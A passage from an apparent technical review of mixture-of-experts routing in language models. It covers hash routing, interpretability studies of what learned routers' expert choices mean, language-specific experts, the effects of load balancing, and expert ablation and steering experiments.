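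The paper's largest test used models with 4.5 billion parameters and compared hash routing with BASE, a learned method that solves for an assignment giving each expert the same number of tokens. Hash routing was ahead throughout the 40,000-step run and completed about 11 percent more steps per second. BASE became slightly unstable late in training, presumably because its assignments kept shifting.

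Hash routing kept a small lead over Switch after fine-tuning on conversations, with a perplexity of 13.45 compared with 13.61 for the best version of Switch. The small dense model had a perplexity of 14.21. A dense model with about as many parameters as the 64-expert models did better than all three, at 12.83, but it uses more computation per token.

Roller and colleagues write that their results "perhaps suggest that none of the current approaches are routing particularly well". They were judging quality in 2021, and similar perplexities don't by themselves show that learned routes lack meaning.

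### Several tables in one layer

A single table can assign two words to the same expert when different experts would suit them better. Roller and colleagues therefore also tried splitting each expert into segments and using a separate table for each segment. With two tables, "bank" might get its first segment from E3 and its second from E1. The layer joins the segments into one feed-forward network of the usual size.

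In a layer with 32 experts, perplexity fell from 23.58 with one table to 23.48 with two, 23.38 with four and 23.28 with eight, while the total parameter count stayed the same. With 16 experts, four tables gave the lowest perplexity and eight were slightly worse.

The record of a token is then up to eight numbers per layer, which is still short and depends only on the token. But there is no longer a single expert to describe for each word. The network that processes "bank" combines pieces that are each shared with a different set of words. Eight tables and 32 experts allow about a trillion combinations, so almost every word has its own network, and the log is enough to identify that network but not to understand what it does.

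### Hash routing in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek uses hash routing in models far larger than those of 2021. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the first three MoE layers use it in both Flash, which has 43 layers, and Pro, which has 61. The previous version had dense feed-forward networks in its first few layers, so the hash tables didn't replace learned routers. Each token goes to six of 256 routed experts in Flash and six of 384 in Pro.

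The model still learns how to weight the experts. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.model*, documentation for an implementation that follows DeepSeek's official code, describes a table with one row per token and one column for each expert the token gets. Training can't change the table, but the layer still has a router matrix and uses it to compute the output weights. The documentation of FlashInfer, a library of routines for running language models, gives the formula. If $T(x)$ is the set of experts in the token's row and $s_i$ the router's raw number for expert $i$, the weight is

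$$g_i = \frac{\sqrt{\ln(1+e^{s_i})}}{\sum_{j \in T(x)} \sqrt{\ln(1+e^{s_j})}}.$$

A reader can therefore see from the weights in the log when the model treated the same token differently in two contexts, even though the experts are fixed. For example, if each token had two experts instead of six, the row for "bank" might contain E3 and E1. In a sentence about a river, the two square roots might be 0.9 and 0.3, which gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. In a sentence about a lender, they might be 0.4 and 0.6, which gives 0.40 and 0.60. The router can reduce the weight of an expert in the row to almost nothing, but it can't bring in an expert from outside the row.

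A log without weights, such as the one vLLM returns, misses all of this. For Flash it would contain 43 × 6 = 258 expert numbers per token, of which 18 come from the tables and depend only on the token, not its context. Anyone looking for signs of context or subject in the routing should leave those 18 out. The same 18 numbers are also likely to be enough to recover the text. There are about 369 billion ways to choose six experts from 256, and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. If the table is random, probably no two tokens have the same six experts even in a single layer.

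*DeepSeek-V4* describes the tables only as a predefined function of the token's ID number, so it isn't clear whether they are random, balanced by frequency or something else. Anyone with the tables could check by listing the tokens assigned to each expert, which would number about 3,000 per expert in Flash if the table spreads the vocabulary evenly.

The reason for using hash routing is also unclear. The report's architecture and pre-training sections include no ablation that trains the same model with learned routers or dense networks in those three layers. The models did well overall, but they differ from the previous version in too many other ways to attribute their performance to the tables.

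DeepSeek's choice of the earliest layers is a little surprising, because Roller and colleagues found that a single hash layer worked better later in the model, though even in the first layer it did as well as Switch did in later layers. DeepSeek may have chosen the first layers because hidden states there have gathered little context, so a learned router would mostly respond to the token's identity anyway.

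Training stability is another possible motive. DeepSeek found that sudden jumps in the training loss coincided with extreme values in the MoE layers, which routing seemed to make worse. During these jumps, it chooses experts using the router's parameters from some steps earlier, so that the choices don't change in step with the rest of the network. With a fixed table, the choices don't depend on the rest of the network at all, but *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't present its hash layers as part of this remedy.

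## What the choices of learned routers correspond to

The maker of a hash table decides what its entries correspond to, but nobody knows in advance what a learned router's expert numbers stand for, so researchers run text through the trained model and look for patterns. Nearly all of them have studied language models that use token choice, so we know far more about what routing decisions mean in that family than in the other three.

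### Words and syntax, but few topics

BASE (2021) and ST-MoE (2022) examined which tokens each expert received and found some patterns of vocabulary and syntax. According to Lasy and colleagues, the degree of specialisation varied so much that the routing was hard to interpret.

Mixtral's developers (2024) tested whether its experts specialized by topic. They used the Pile, a text collection divided by source, such as arXiv papers and GitHub code, and measured what share of each expert's tokens came from each source. The shares varied little, and the developers concluded that routing followed syntax more closely than topic. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suspect this is because Mixtral's experts began as copies of one trained dense network.

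In OpenMoE (2024), routing seemed to depend mostly on the token's identity, regardless of context. Wang and colleagues found that context did affect routing in gpt-oss-20b. When they put the word "apple" in an everyday text and in a programming text, the first layer sent it to largely the same experts both times, but the experts differed more in later layers. Wang and colleagues believe OpenMoE's result came from too little training, but they didn't test this.

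Lasy and colleagues measured how well the current token alone predicts whether the router will pick an expert. They used the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of positive predictions that are right and the recall $R$ is the share of real cases that the predictions find. In layer 11 of OLMoE the current token gave an F1 of 0.56, and in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b only 0.30. The score for gpt-oss-20b was higher in layer 4, at 0.47, which fits the "apple" example. How much of the routing a list of words can explain therefore depends on the model and the layer.

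*OLMoE* (2024), the paper that introduced that model, defined four measures that others have since reused. Router saturation is the share of expert choices partway through training that match those of the finished model. With 8 of 64 experts chosen for each token, random routing would score 12.5 percent, and OLMoE reached up to about 80 percent after 40 percent of its training. Saturation shows when the routing settled but not what it means, since a hash table would score 100 percent from the first step. Expert co-activation is how often two experts process the same token. Domain specialisation compares the routing of text from different sources, and vocabulary specialisation compares the routing of different tokens.

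Vocabulary specialisation can be expressed as a normalised entropy. If a share $q_v$ of an expert's tokens are vocabulary item $v$, and the vocabulary has $V$ items, the measure is

$$\frac{-\sum_v q_v \log q_v}{\log V}.$$

The score is 0 if the expert receives only one token and 1 if it receives every token equally often. For models with 256 experts, *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) reports 0.366 with a standard router and 0.330 with one that compares directions. These values are hard to interpret without a baseline. A few common words make up much of any text, so even an expert that received tokens at random would score below 1.

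The same paper takes a co-activation of about 0.0002 as a sign that experts are selected largely independently. But those models use four experts per token, which gives 6 pairs out of a possible 32,640. If the figure is an average over all pairs, it has to be about 0.00018 however the router behaves.

### One subject or many fragments

Lasy and colleagues note that text contains far more fine-grained categories, which they call micro-domains, than a layer has experts, so each expert has to cover several. Anatomy, diseases and medical procedures might be three micro-domains. Their Domain Specialisation Hypothesis is that an expert's micro-domains are similar and together form one subject, such as medicine, while their Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis is that an expert's micro-domains are mostly unrelated.

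Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations for why training produces the second arrangement, though they tested neither directly. They argue that two kinds of input interfere less inside one network if they rarely occur together, so an expert could learn one operation for spices and another for computer code. They also suggest that load balancing scatters related inputs across experts.

The micro-domains were found using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a small number of active features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the hidden state, and people can often name it from the texts where it is active. The autoencoders for OLMoE have 32,768 features, of which 32 are active per token. Those for gpt-oss-20b have 131,072 features, of which 64 or 128 are active.

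The next step is to find the features that lead the router to an expert. Let $h_i$ be the router's raw number for expert $i$ and $\tau_i$ the $k$th highest number among all the other experts. Expert $i$ gets the token if its margin $m_i = h_i - \tau_i$ is positive. If feature $f$ has strength $z_f$ and direction $d_f$, its contribution to the margin is approximately

$$c_{if} = z_f\, d_f^{\top} \nabla m_i,$$

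where $\nabla m_i$ describes how the margin changes with the hidden state.

In the three-token example, with k = 1 and the logarithms of the affinity scores as the raw numbers, "rates" has −0.80 for E3 and −1.05 for E2, so E3's margin is 0.25. If a feature for financial terms adds 0.40 to that margin, removing the feature would change the margin to −0.15 and send "rates" to E2.

A feature's rank for an expert depends on its average positive contribution on tokens routed to that expert, minus its average on other tokens. Each feature can belong to only one expert.

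Lasy and colleagues then took the 20 highest-ranked features for each expert. A language model described each feature, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. The features of an expert that covered a single subject would all be in one group, while random assignment to 50 equally large groups would spread them over 16.6 on average.

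This is strong evidence against one subject per expert. Requiring exactly one group is a little strict, since a broad subject could cover several of the 50, but 11 is far more than several. How much thematic order remains is less clear. Real groups differ in size, which lowers the number expected by chance, so experts may be closer to random than the comparison with 16.6 suggests. But assigning each feature to only one expert may split up features that two experts share, making each expert look more mixed than it is.

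Expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b is one such mixture. Its features include words for bruises and other injuries, punctuation in code and legal citations, the last parts of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Another expert's features include both instructions in C and C++ code and herbs and spices.

Lasy and colleagues also repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For each expert and source, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by the source's share of all tokens. A value of 1 means the expert has no preference for or against that source. A few experts strongly preferred GitHub or arXiv, but most values were close to 1. If each source had its own experts, most values would be near 0 and a few would be very high. Experts could still specialize in subjects that cut across the sources, as Lasy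 and colleagues acknowledge.

### Scoring the explanations

RouterInterp turns an expert's list of features into prose, which is easier to read. For each of the expert's top 45 features, Claude Sonnet 5 received passages where the feature was active and the token went to the expert, and others where the feature was active but the token went elsewhere. It used these passages to write a description of when the router picks the expert.

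Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then judged 100 new passages for each expert, deciding whether at least one highlighted token, in its context, matched the description. In 15 of the passages, the highlighted tokens had gone to the expert. In the other 85, no token had gone to the expert, and the highlights were random. The 15 percent is close to the 12.5 percent of tokens that an average expert receives in these models.

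| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Description from passages where the expert's output is largest | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp description | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The first row is the F1 of a scorer that accepts everything. It finds all 15 real cases, but only 15 percent of the cases it accepts are real, so $F_1 = 2 \times 0.15 \times 1 / 1.15 = 0.26$. On gpt-oss-20b, a list of frequent tokens is therefore barely better than no information.

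For gpt-oss-20b, one version of RouterInterp had an average precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64. If 15 of 100 passages involved the expert, it would find about 10 of them and wrongly accept about 11 others. Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because about 84 of the 100 answers would be right, while always answering "no" would be right 85 times without finding a single case. A reader with one of these descriptions can therefore make a useful guess about which passages involve the expert, but about half of their "yes" answers will be wrong.

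The autoencoder features seem to account for much of the improvement. Descriptions based on whole passages, without features, scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b. They were too broad, with recall of 0.81 and precision of 0.30. Descriptions based on pairs of neighbouring words also scored 0.42, but with higher precision and lower recall.

The descriptions also grow longer as they improve. Going from 25 features to 45 added about 90 tokens of text and only 0.03 to the score. A description that joins many alternatives with "or" can be accurate but tiring to use.

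Some of the remaining error may come from putting the features into words. When Lasy and colleagues gave a simple classifier the features themselves, it predicted the choice of expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b with an F1 of 0.73, while the descriptions for that layer scored about 0.46. The two tests differ in their details, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the wording. The classifier also needed many features. With only the strongest feature per token, its score dropped to 0.19, lower than with the current token alone.

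A small check with people supports using a model as the scorer. On 150 passages, two people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time and with the model 86 percent of the time.

### Why other descriptions scored above 0.8

Herbst and colleagues report F1 scores above 0.8 for most of the experts they described. They covered eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. For each expert, they picked the 20 passages with the largest single contribution to a hidden state, measured as the length of the expert's output vector times its routing weight, $g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$. Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote a one-sentence description from these passages and from the words that the expert's output made more likely.

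Herbst and colleagues found experts with roles narrower than a subject. One OLMoE expert handles the ends of chemical words such as "glutamine", and another closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas. A Qwen3 expert responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. The researchers call these task experts, though they also found some experts with a broader subject, such as patents and law.

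Their scores aren't comparable with those of Lasy and colleagues, mainly because their test had 10 positive and 10 negative passages. Always answering "yes" on such a test gives an F1 of 0.67. If a description leads the scorer to accept 8 of the 10 positives and 2 of the 10 negatives, the F1 is 0.80. With the same error rates on 15 positives and 85 negatives, the scorer would accept 12 positives and 17 negatives, and the F1 would be 0.55.

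Scores also depend on the choice of passages. Herbst and colleagues tested their descriptions on passages where the expert had been highly active, and their scoring allowed rough matches. Under Lasy and colleagues' conditions, the same description method scored 0.38 and 0.31 (see table). On OLMoE, 19 percent of the descriptions were so narrow that they scored zero.

That retest is somewhat unfair to the method, because the descriptions cover the tokens on which an expert has the largest effect, not all the tokens the router sends it. The two sets of results may even be compatible. An expert could have a strong effect when closing LaTeX brackets and also receive many unrelated tokens that it hardly changes. Someone reading the routing log would see all of those tokens, so the expert would appear to handle a mixture of unrelated things.

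Herbst and colleagues also sorted the vocabulary into clusters and measured how far the mix of clusters routed to each expert departed from the average for its layer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because a small sample can look specialised by accident, they compared the results with simulated experts that received the same number of tokens at random. OLMoE's routing was selective early on and again in the middle layers. In late layers, the words that experts promoted became much more distinctive, especially when the vocabulary was divided into 5,000 clusters.

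The measure is higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which has been taken as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the measure can only stay the same or rise if each broad cluster splits into smaller ones. Some increase would therefore appear even if the experts specialised in broad subjects.

Herbst and colleagues tried to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech, from a few neurons at a time in 12 models. A single neuron was often enough in an MoE expert but rarely in a dense network, and the difference was larger when each token used a smaller share of the experts. The comparison somewhat favours MoE models because it uses the best result from any expert in any layer, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts. Readable neurons also don't guarantee readable routing because, as Lasy and colleagues point out, an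 expert could keep its features separate while the router sends it unrelated kinds of text.

### Similar hidden states, similar experts

Wang and colleagues explain routing patterns without assuming that experts have subjects at all. A token-choice router multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, so the scores of two tokens with hidden states $x$ and $x'$ differ by $W_r(x - x')$. It follows that

$$\lVert W_r x - W_r x' \rVert \le \lVert W_r \rVert\, \lVert x - x' \rVert,$$

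where $\lVert W_r \rVert$ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. Two similar hidden states must get similar scores. Wang and colleagues prove a tighter version that considers only the directions in which hidden states vary most.

The reverse doesn't hold, because two very different hidden states can get the same scores if they differ only in ways that the matrix ignores. In the middle layers of five models, Wang and colleagues found that pairs of tokens with similar hidden states always had similar scores, while dissimilar pairs had either similar or different ones. Their summary calls similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" for similar routing, but their plots support only the claim that it is sufficient. Tokens with similar scores can still go to different experts when two experts are nearly tied, as in Zhu's experiment.

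On this account, web pages and mathematics use different experts on average because their hidden states differ. Wang and colleagues compared 100 texts of each kind and found that pairs from different collections had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same collection. An expert number then identifies a region of the space of hidden states, which a person can name only if it happens to match a human category. This is compatible with the findings of Lasy and colleagues, since their features are directions in the same space.

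Wang and colleagues give three cases where the match fails. The first uses solutions by 60 models to 30 mathematics competition problems. The researchers ran the solutions through three MoE models and compared the most-used experts, which together handled 80 percent of the routing choices. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared only about 60 percent of these experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model. The routing evidently reflects how a solution is written at least as much as which problem it solves. The 60 percent is hard to judge because, if all experts were used equally, each set would contain 80 percent of them, and two random sets of that size would overlap by 67 percent on this measure.

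In the second case, the routing of a prompt didn't predict the routing of the answer. Ling-mini, an instruction-trained model, used almost the same experts to read both questions in a pair. When it answered them, the routing diverged sharply for some pairs but not for others.

In the third, more extreme case, the later layers of gpt-oss-20b used the same experts for a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. The routing differed only once the model began to answer the question. Wang and colleagues suspect that late layers prepare the fixed opening that gpt-oss uses for its answers, whatever the prompt. They didn't find a comparable effect in a version of ERNIE that isn't trained to reason at length. Anyone inferring a conversation's topic from its routing log should at least include the generated text.

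### Experts for particular languages

Routing follows language more clearly than topic. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, studied Qwen3-30B-A3B with BELEBELE, a reading test in many languages whose subject matter varies little. They counted how often tokens of each language went to each expert. Languages from the same family or with similar writing systems, such as Russian and Ukrainian or Chinese and Japanese, had similar routing.

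The differences between languages were largest in the early and late layers and smallest in the middle. Experts that Chen and colleagues call language-exclusive followed the same pattern. If a fraction $p_i^{(\ell)}$ of the tokens in language $\ell$ go to expert $i$, the language's share of that expert is

$$W_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{p_i^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell'} p_i^{(\ell')}}.$$

An expert counts as exclusive to a language if it is among the experts that language uses most and this share exceeds a threshold. English and Chinese, the main languages in training, had the most exclusive experts. Swahili and Bengali had more of them than languages with plenty of training data, such as German and French, which mostly used shared experts. When Chen and colleagues blocked a language's exclusive experts in early or late layers, performance fell mainly in that language.

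"Exclusive" is a strong word for what the formula measures, because the formula gives every language equal weight. Suppose an expert receives 30 percent of Swahili tokens and 2 percent of the tokens in each of nine other languages. The formula gives Swahili a share of 0.30 / 0.48, or about 63 percent. But if only 1 percent of the tokens in a collection are Swahili, Swahili makes up only about 13 percent of the tokens the expert receives. An expert may therefore matter a great deal for a language while mostly processing tokens from other languages. Lasy and colleagues make a similar objection to reports of language experts, using Spanish as their example.

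Part of the pattern may also come from vocabulary. Arabic and English share few tokens, so a router that responded only to token identity would separate them too. This could explain the separation in early layers, but it is unlikely to explain the middle layers, where languages with different scripts share more experts.

### How load balancing can scatter a subject

The difference between languages and topics may depend partly on how developers train routers. If training balances the load within each text separately, a Hebrew article and a Thai article must each use all the experts about equally, so no expert can specialise in either language. Balancing over many texts together lets some experts take the Hebrew and others the Thai while keeping the total load even.

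Wang and colleagues derive the effect for a simplified router. Write the hidden state of token $i$ as $x_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is what all the tokens in the batch have in common and the $\xi_i$ average to zero. When the scores are small, softmax is nearly linear, and expert $e$ gets an average score of about

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(1 + (W_r\mu)_e - \overline{W_r\mu}\Big),$$

where $N$ is the number of experts and the bar marks an average over them. These averages are equal only if $W_r\mu$ has the same value for every expert. Adding the same number to every expert's score doesn't change their ranking, so the common part no longer affects the routing. If the whole batch is about medicine, "medical" belongs to $\mu$, and the balancing penalty trains the router to ignore it.

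They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, whose router responds only weakly to the direction its hidden states share, and not in Trinity-Mini, which has no balancing penalty. The two models were also trained differently in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the penalty's effect.

Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *MoE Routing Testbed*, training small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. The models have one layer with 32 experts, enough for four per language, and send each token to four experts. Because the correct grouping of tokens by language is known, one can measure specialisation directly. Routing purity is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over the experts. It is 1 if every expert receives only one language and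 1/8 if every expert receives all eight equally. The calculation leaves out tokens such as digits and punctuation, which occur in every language.

A second measure, expert utilisation, shows how evenly tokens are spread across the experts. If there are $N$ experts and $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, utilisation is $\sum_i \min(f_i, 1/N)$. For example, when "the" and "bank" go to E1, "rates" goes to E3 and E2 gets none, utilisation is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3.

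Falke and colleagues compared 98 configurations, with four balancing methods applied over 1 to 64 texts at a time. When they balanced each text separately, almost any gain in purity reduced utilisation, but balancing over more texts let the models have more of both. The choice of balancing method made little difference, so the bias used in DeepSeek-V4 doesn't by itself protect specialisation better than a penalty. Capacity limits that dropped tokens also reduced the highest purity.

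According to Falke and colleagues, many training programs balance expert use over the texts on one processor, which in large training runs is often a single text. Mixed experts may therefore be partly a side effect of common software settings. Lasy and colleagues make much the same argument for unrelated micro-domains. However, the batch size of gpt-oss-20b is unknown, and nobody has retrained the model with different balancing to see whether its experts become easier to describe.

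A readable division of tokens didn't necessarily harm quality in the testbed. Falke and colleagues built a reference router that sent about half of the tokens, those most typical of one language, to that language's four experts and let the model route the rest. This router had a lower loss than every learned router they tried, but forcing all the tokens to follow their language did worse than learned routing. A readable division did harm quality in the experiments of Roller and colleagues, where a table that kept similar words together did worse than a random one. Languages may be a better basis for dividing the work than clusters of similar words.

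Eight languages in mostly different scripts are about the easiest categories for a router to separate, while a topic such as medicine has much less distinctive vocabulary. Falke and colleagues also trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on an ordinary mixture of text. Balancing over 64 texts gave a lower loss than balancing over 4 or 16, especially on mathematics and scientific papers. This is consistent with better specialisation, but there were no language labels to confirm it.

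The form of the router may also affect how much experts specialize by text source. In *ReMoE* (2024), an expert runs whenever its score is positive, so the number of experts can vary from token to token. In a small model with eight experts, one middle-layer expert received more than half of the tokens from arXiv, GitHub and the question site StackExchange. In an ordinary token-choice model of the same size, most experts received about the same share of tokens from every source.

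### Expert choice, soft routing and hash routing

All the explanation scores above come from token-choice models, and Lasy et al. leave expert choice to future work. For soft routing, the closest results are the per-dataset averages that Muqeeth et al. and Zhong et al. published for their merged experts. Those averages don't show whether a person could predict how a new text would be routed.

The same test would be harder to apply to the other families. Under expert choice, a reader with a perfect description of how an expert scores tokens would still make mistakes without knowing the cutoff for that batch. Soft MoE produces weights instead of yes-or-no choices, so the tester would first have to choose a minimum weight to count as a yes.

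The test would be too easy with hash routing, because a list of the tokens assigned to an expert would score 1 even if the table were random. That is twice RouterInterp's score on gpt-oss-20b. A fair comparison would have to count the description's length as well as its score.

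## Whether the recorded allocation explains the output

To find out whether an expert's computation affected an answer, researchers remove an expert or force tokens to use one, then compare the model's predictions with and without the change. The routing rule partly determines what this comparison measures, because removing an expert has different effects under different rules.

### Removing an expert under each rule

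Suppose we remove E1 in "the bank rates", starting from the allocations worked out in earlier sections.

| Rule | With E1 | Without E1 |
|---|---|---|
| Token choice, k = 1 | "the" and "bank" go to E1 | "the" moves to E2 and "bank" to E3 |
| Expert choice | E1 picks "bank" | "bank" gets no expert |
| Soft MoE | E1's output has weights of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.20 for the three words | All three words lose that contribution |
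| Parameter merging | One merged parameter is 0.79 | It becomes −0.12, and all three words go through the new network |
| Hash routing | E1 processes "rates" | "rates" gets no expert |

In token choice, one way to remove an expert is to set its output to zero after the router has chosen. Another is to block the expert before the choice, so the next-ranked expert takes its place. With k = 2 and softmax after selection, the token "bank" has weights of 0.67 for E1 and 0.33 for E3. Blocking E1 raises E3's weight to 0.75 and brings in E2 with 0.25. If the prediction changes, the cause could be the loss of E1, the arrival of E2 or the larger weight on E3. Zeroing E1's output avoids this ambiguity because it leaves E3's weight at 0.33 and doesn't bring in E2.

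In expert choice, the effect of removing an expert also depends on how we remove it. If we zero E1's output, "bank" loses its only contribution in this example, and the other experts keep their tokens. But if we delete E1's score before the softmax, the remaining scores rise by different amounts, so E2 switches from "rates" to "the" and E3 from "rates" to "bank".

In Soft MoE, removing one expert affects every token, but usually only slightly. With 128 slots, the average combine weight is below 1 percent. Hash routing allows the cleanest experiment because the table lists the affected token types in advance. All other tokens can serve as a comparison group, at least within that layer. Forcing a token onto a different expert would be less informative under hash routing, since that expert never processed the token in training.

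The experiments below all use token choice.

### Does the log predict which experts matter?

If a routing log explained the output, experts with large weights should affect the output more than experts with small ones. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (*From Observation to Intervention*, 2026) tested this in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. At 200 token positions per layer, they zeroed the active expert with the largest weight, then the one with the smallest, and compared how much each removal hurt next-token prediction.

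The weight predicted the effect in only one of the 15 layers tested, the last layer of OLMoE, and only weakly, with an average difference of 0.23 standard deviations. Four statistics computed over a whole text collection, including how often an expert runs and how large its output usually is, did no better, and none passed both of the study's significance tests in any layer. Each test used 200 positions, so it could have missed small effects.

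The weights aren't arbitrary, though, because in Qwen1.5-MoE, experts with larger weights also changed the hidden state more at every layer tested. In OLMoE, larger changes to the hidden state seemed to matter for the prediction mainly in the last layer.

A further test removed several of OLMoE's eight active experts at once, starting with the one given the largest weight. In the five layers tested among the first ten, removing seven of the eight raised the average loss by at most 0.083, which is about 9 percent higher perplexity. In the last layer the average loss rose by 0.431, or about 54 percent higher perplexity. Even there the median rise was below 0.02, so the removal barely affected most tokens but sharply raised the loss on a minority. A log lists eight experts for both kinds of token. Each removal affected only one layer at one position, so the results don't show that a model could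 do without most of its experts everywhere.

Some experts seem to matter for particular facts. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) looks for the experts responsible for an answer using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. Switching off the experts found for a question disrupted its answer much more often than switching off random ones, though far from always. Switching off experts found for a different question did only 2 to 3 percent more damage than switching off random ones. The method was much less effective for questions the model answered correctly in more than 80 percent of languages.

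### Forcing tokens onto other experts

Removing one expert may change the output little because the other experts compensate. Forcing a token to use chosen experts in many layers is a stronger intervention. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) did this with Qwen3-30B-A3B in *What MoE Routing Controls*. For each kind of token, they found the expert that most often ranked first in each layer, which gives a path through the model. They then added a large bias to the scores of the experts on that path while the model generated text. As a control, they gave the same bias to randomly chosen experts.

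A colon in Python code can introduce a type, as in "total: int", while a colon in a clock time separates hours from minutes. When Athmaram and colleagues sent code colons along the path used for colons in clock times, the share of digits in the output rose from 9 to 79 percent, compared with 2 percent for random paths.

Topics had a much weaker effect on the text. The researchers built a religion path from Chinese words, so that repeating the tokens used to build the path couldn't produce the effect, and applied it to 60 neutral English prompts. The probability of English religion words was about seven times as high as with a random path, but still only 0.8 percent. A money path raised the probability of money words, but the model wrote no more of them than with the random path. Of nine topics, religion and money responded strongly, law weakly, and the other six not reliably.

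One difference may be that digits make further digits more likely. Forcing only the first token onto the clock path raised the share of digits to 21 percent, and forcing the first four raised it to 60 percent. A single religious word probably has less influence on the words that follow.

The bias also gave the chosen expert a weight of about 0.96, compared with about 0.42 for an expert that ranks first without the bias. When Athmaram and colleagues set the weight to 0.42 (0.55 after rescaling), the religion experts still made religion words about three times as likely as in the unmodified model, while random experts did not. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. So which expert is chosen can influence the output, but an expert logged with a typical weight may have little influence.

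These results show that certain experts can push the output in a certain direction, but not that they normally do. The same study removed single experts that the model had chosen by itself, compared them with matched alternatives, and found no reliable drop specific to religion. The test for clock times had little chance of detecting a drop because the model was already 99.98 percent certain. Removing a whole path would be a better test, but the study did not do this.

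The router's choices can also affect whether a model solves a problem. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained only the last layer's router in Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b, which changed the models' results on competition mathematics. They point out that the language-modelling loss scores only the route the model takes. A routing log likewise doesn't show whether a different route would have led to a better answer.

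### Experts built to be readable

A designer could try to make experts whose effects are visible from their parameters. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) did so in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, using a small language model trained on Wikipedia articles. The model has 76 to 84 million parameters and eight layers with 1,024 experts each. They had found in a companion paper that several routing arrangements reached nearly equal quality, and they wanted to know whether individual experts still mattered.

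Each expert has only two vectors, $d_i$ for reading and $u_i$ for writing. If the router gives it weight $w_i$, it adds

$$w_i\, u_i\, \text{SiLU}(d_i \cdot h)$$

to the hidden state $h$. The product $d_i \cdot h$ is a single number, and SiLU is a smooth function that shrinks most negative numbers towards zero. The expert can therefore write only along the direction $u_i$. Comparing $u_i$ with the vectors the model uses to predict words shows which words the expert promotes. One expert promotes "before", "after" and "prior", while another promotes European capitals.

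The geometric router places each token and each expert in a 64-dimensional space and picks the experts whose directions are closest to the token's. Ternovtsii and Bilak steer the model towards an expert by moving the token's position towards that expert's. They also tried removing experts, blocking them and rewriting $u_i$.

- Steering towards an expert for time words raised the probability of such words in 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321 percent. For place names the median increase was 56 percent over 39 prompts.
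- Zeroing one expert after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" reduced the probability of "brain" from 15.6 to 3.9 percent.
- Blocking the time expert reduced the probability of time words by 34 percent, and blocking the place expert reduced that of place names by 23 percent. Blocking the experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely chose them for the test prompts.
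- Rewriting the place expert's output vector reduced the probability of place names by 46 percent and left control prompts unchanged.

This is fairly direct evidence that some experts do what their labels suggest. But the control for blocking is weak. Blocking a random expert changed nothing, but at most 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer process a given token, so the random expert probably wasn't running. Blocking a random expert from among those that did run would be a fairer comparison. The rewriting test has a better control.

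Most experts were also less clear than these examples. The paper's manual inspection found that only 15 percent had word lists that clearly fit one category, and it describes 65 percent as moderately mixed. The paper calls its experts "monosemantic by construction", meaning that each has one meaning, but an expert that writes in one direction can still promote unrelated words.

Ternovtsii and Bilak also compared the experts chosen for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank", and report that 86 percent were different. The router picks four experts in each of three rounds. In each of the first two rounds, the two contexts used seven experts between them and shared one, so six of the seven, or 86 percent, appeared in only one context. In the third round they shared two, so four of the six, or 67 percent, appeared in only one.

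Context clearly affects the routing here, but one word in two phrases is too little evidence for the paper's conclusion that the routing is "genuinely semantic". The phrases differ in their other words as well as in the meaning of "bank". Comparing "muddy river bank" with "steep grassy bank" would show how much the experts change when the meaning stays the same.

### Traceable scores and specialisation

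The model above changes both the router and the experts. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, by the same two researchers, isolates the router. It gives each expert a learned vector $a_i$, called an anchor, and scores a token by the angle between its hidden state and the anchor:

$$r_i = \tau \cos(h, a_i),$$

where $\tau$ is a learned scale shared by all experts. The experts are ordinary small feed-forward networks. The main comparison trained this router and a standard linear one with the same 256 experts per layer, the same training recipe and three random starts each.

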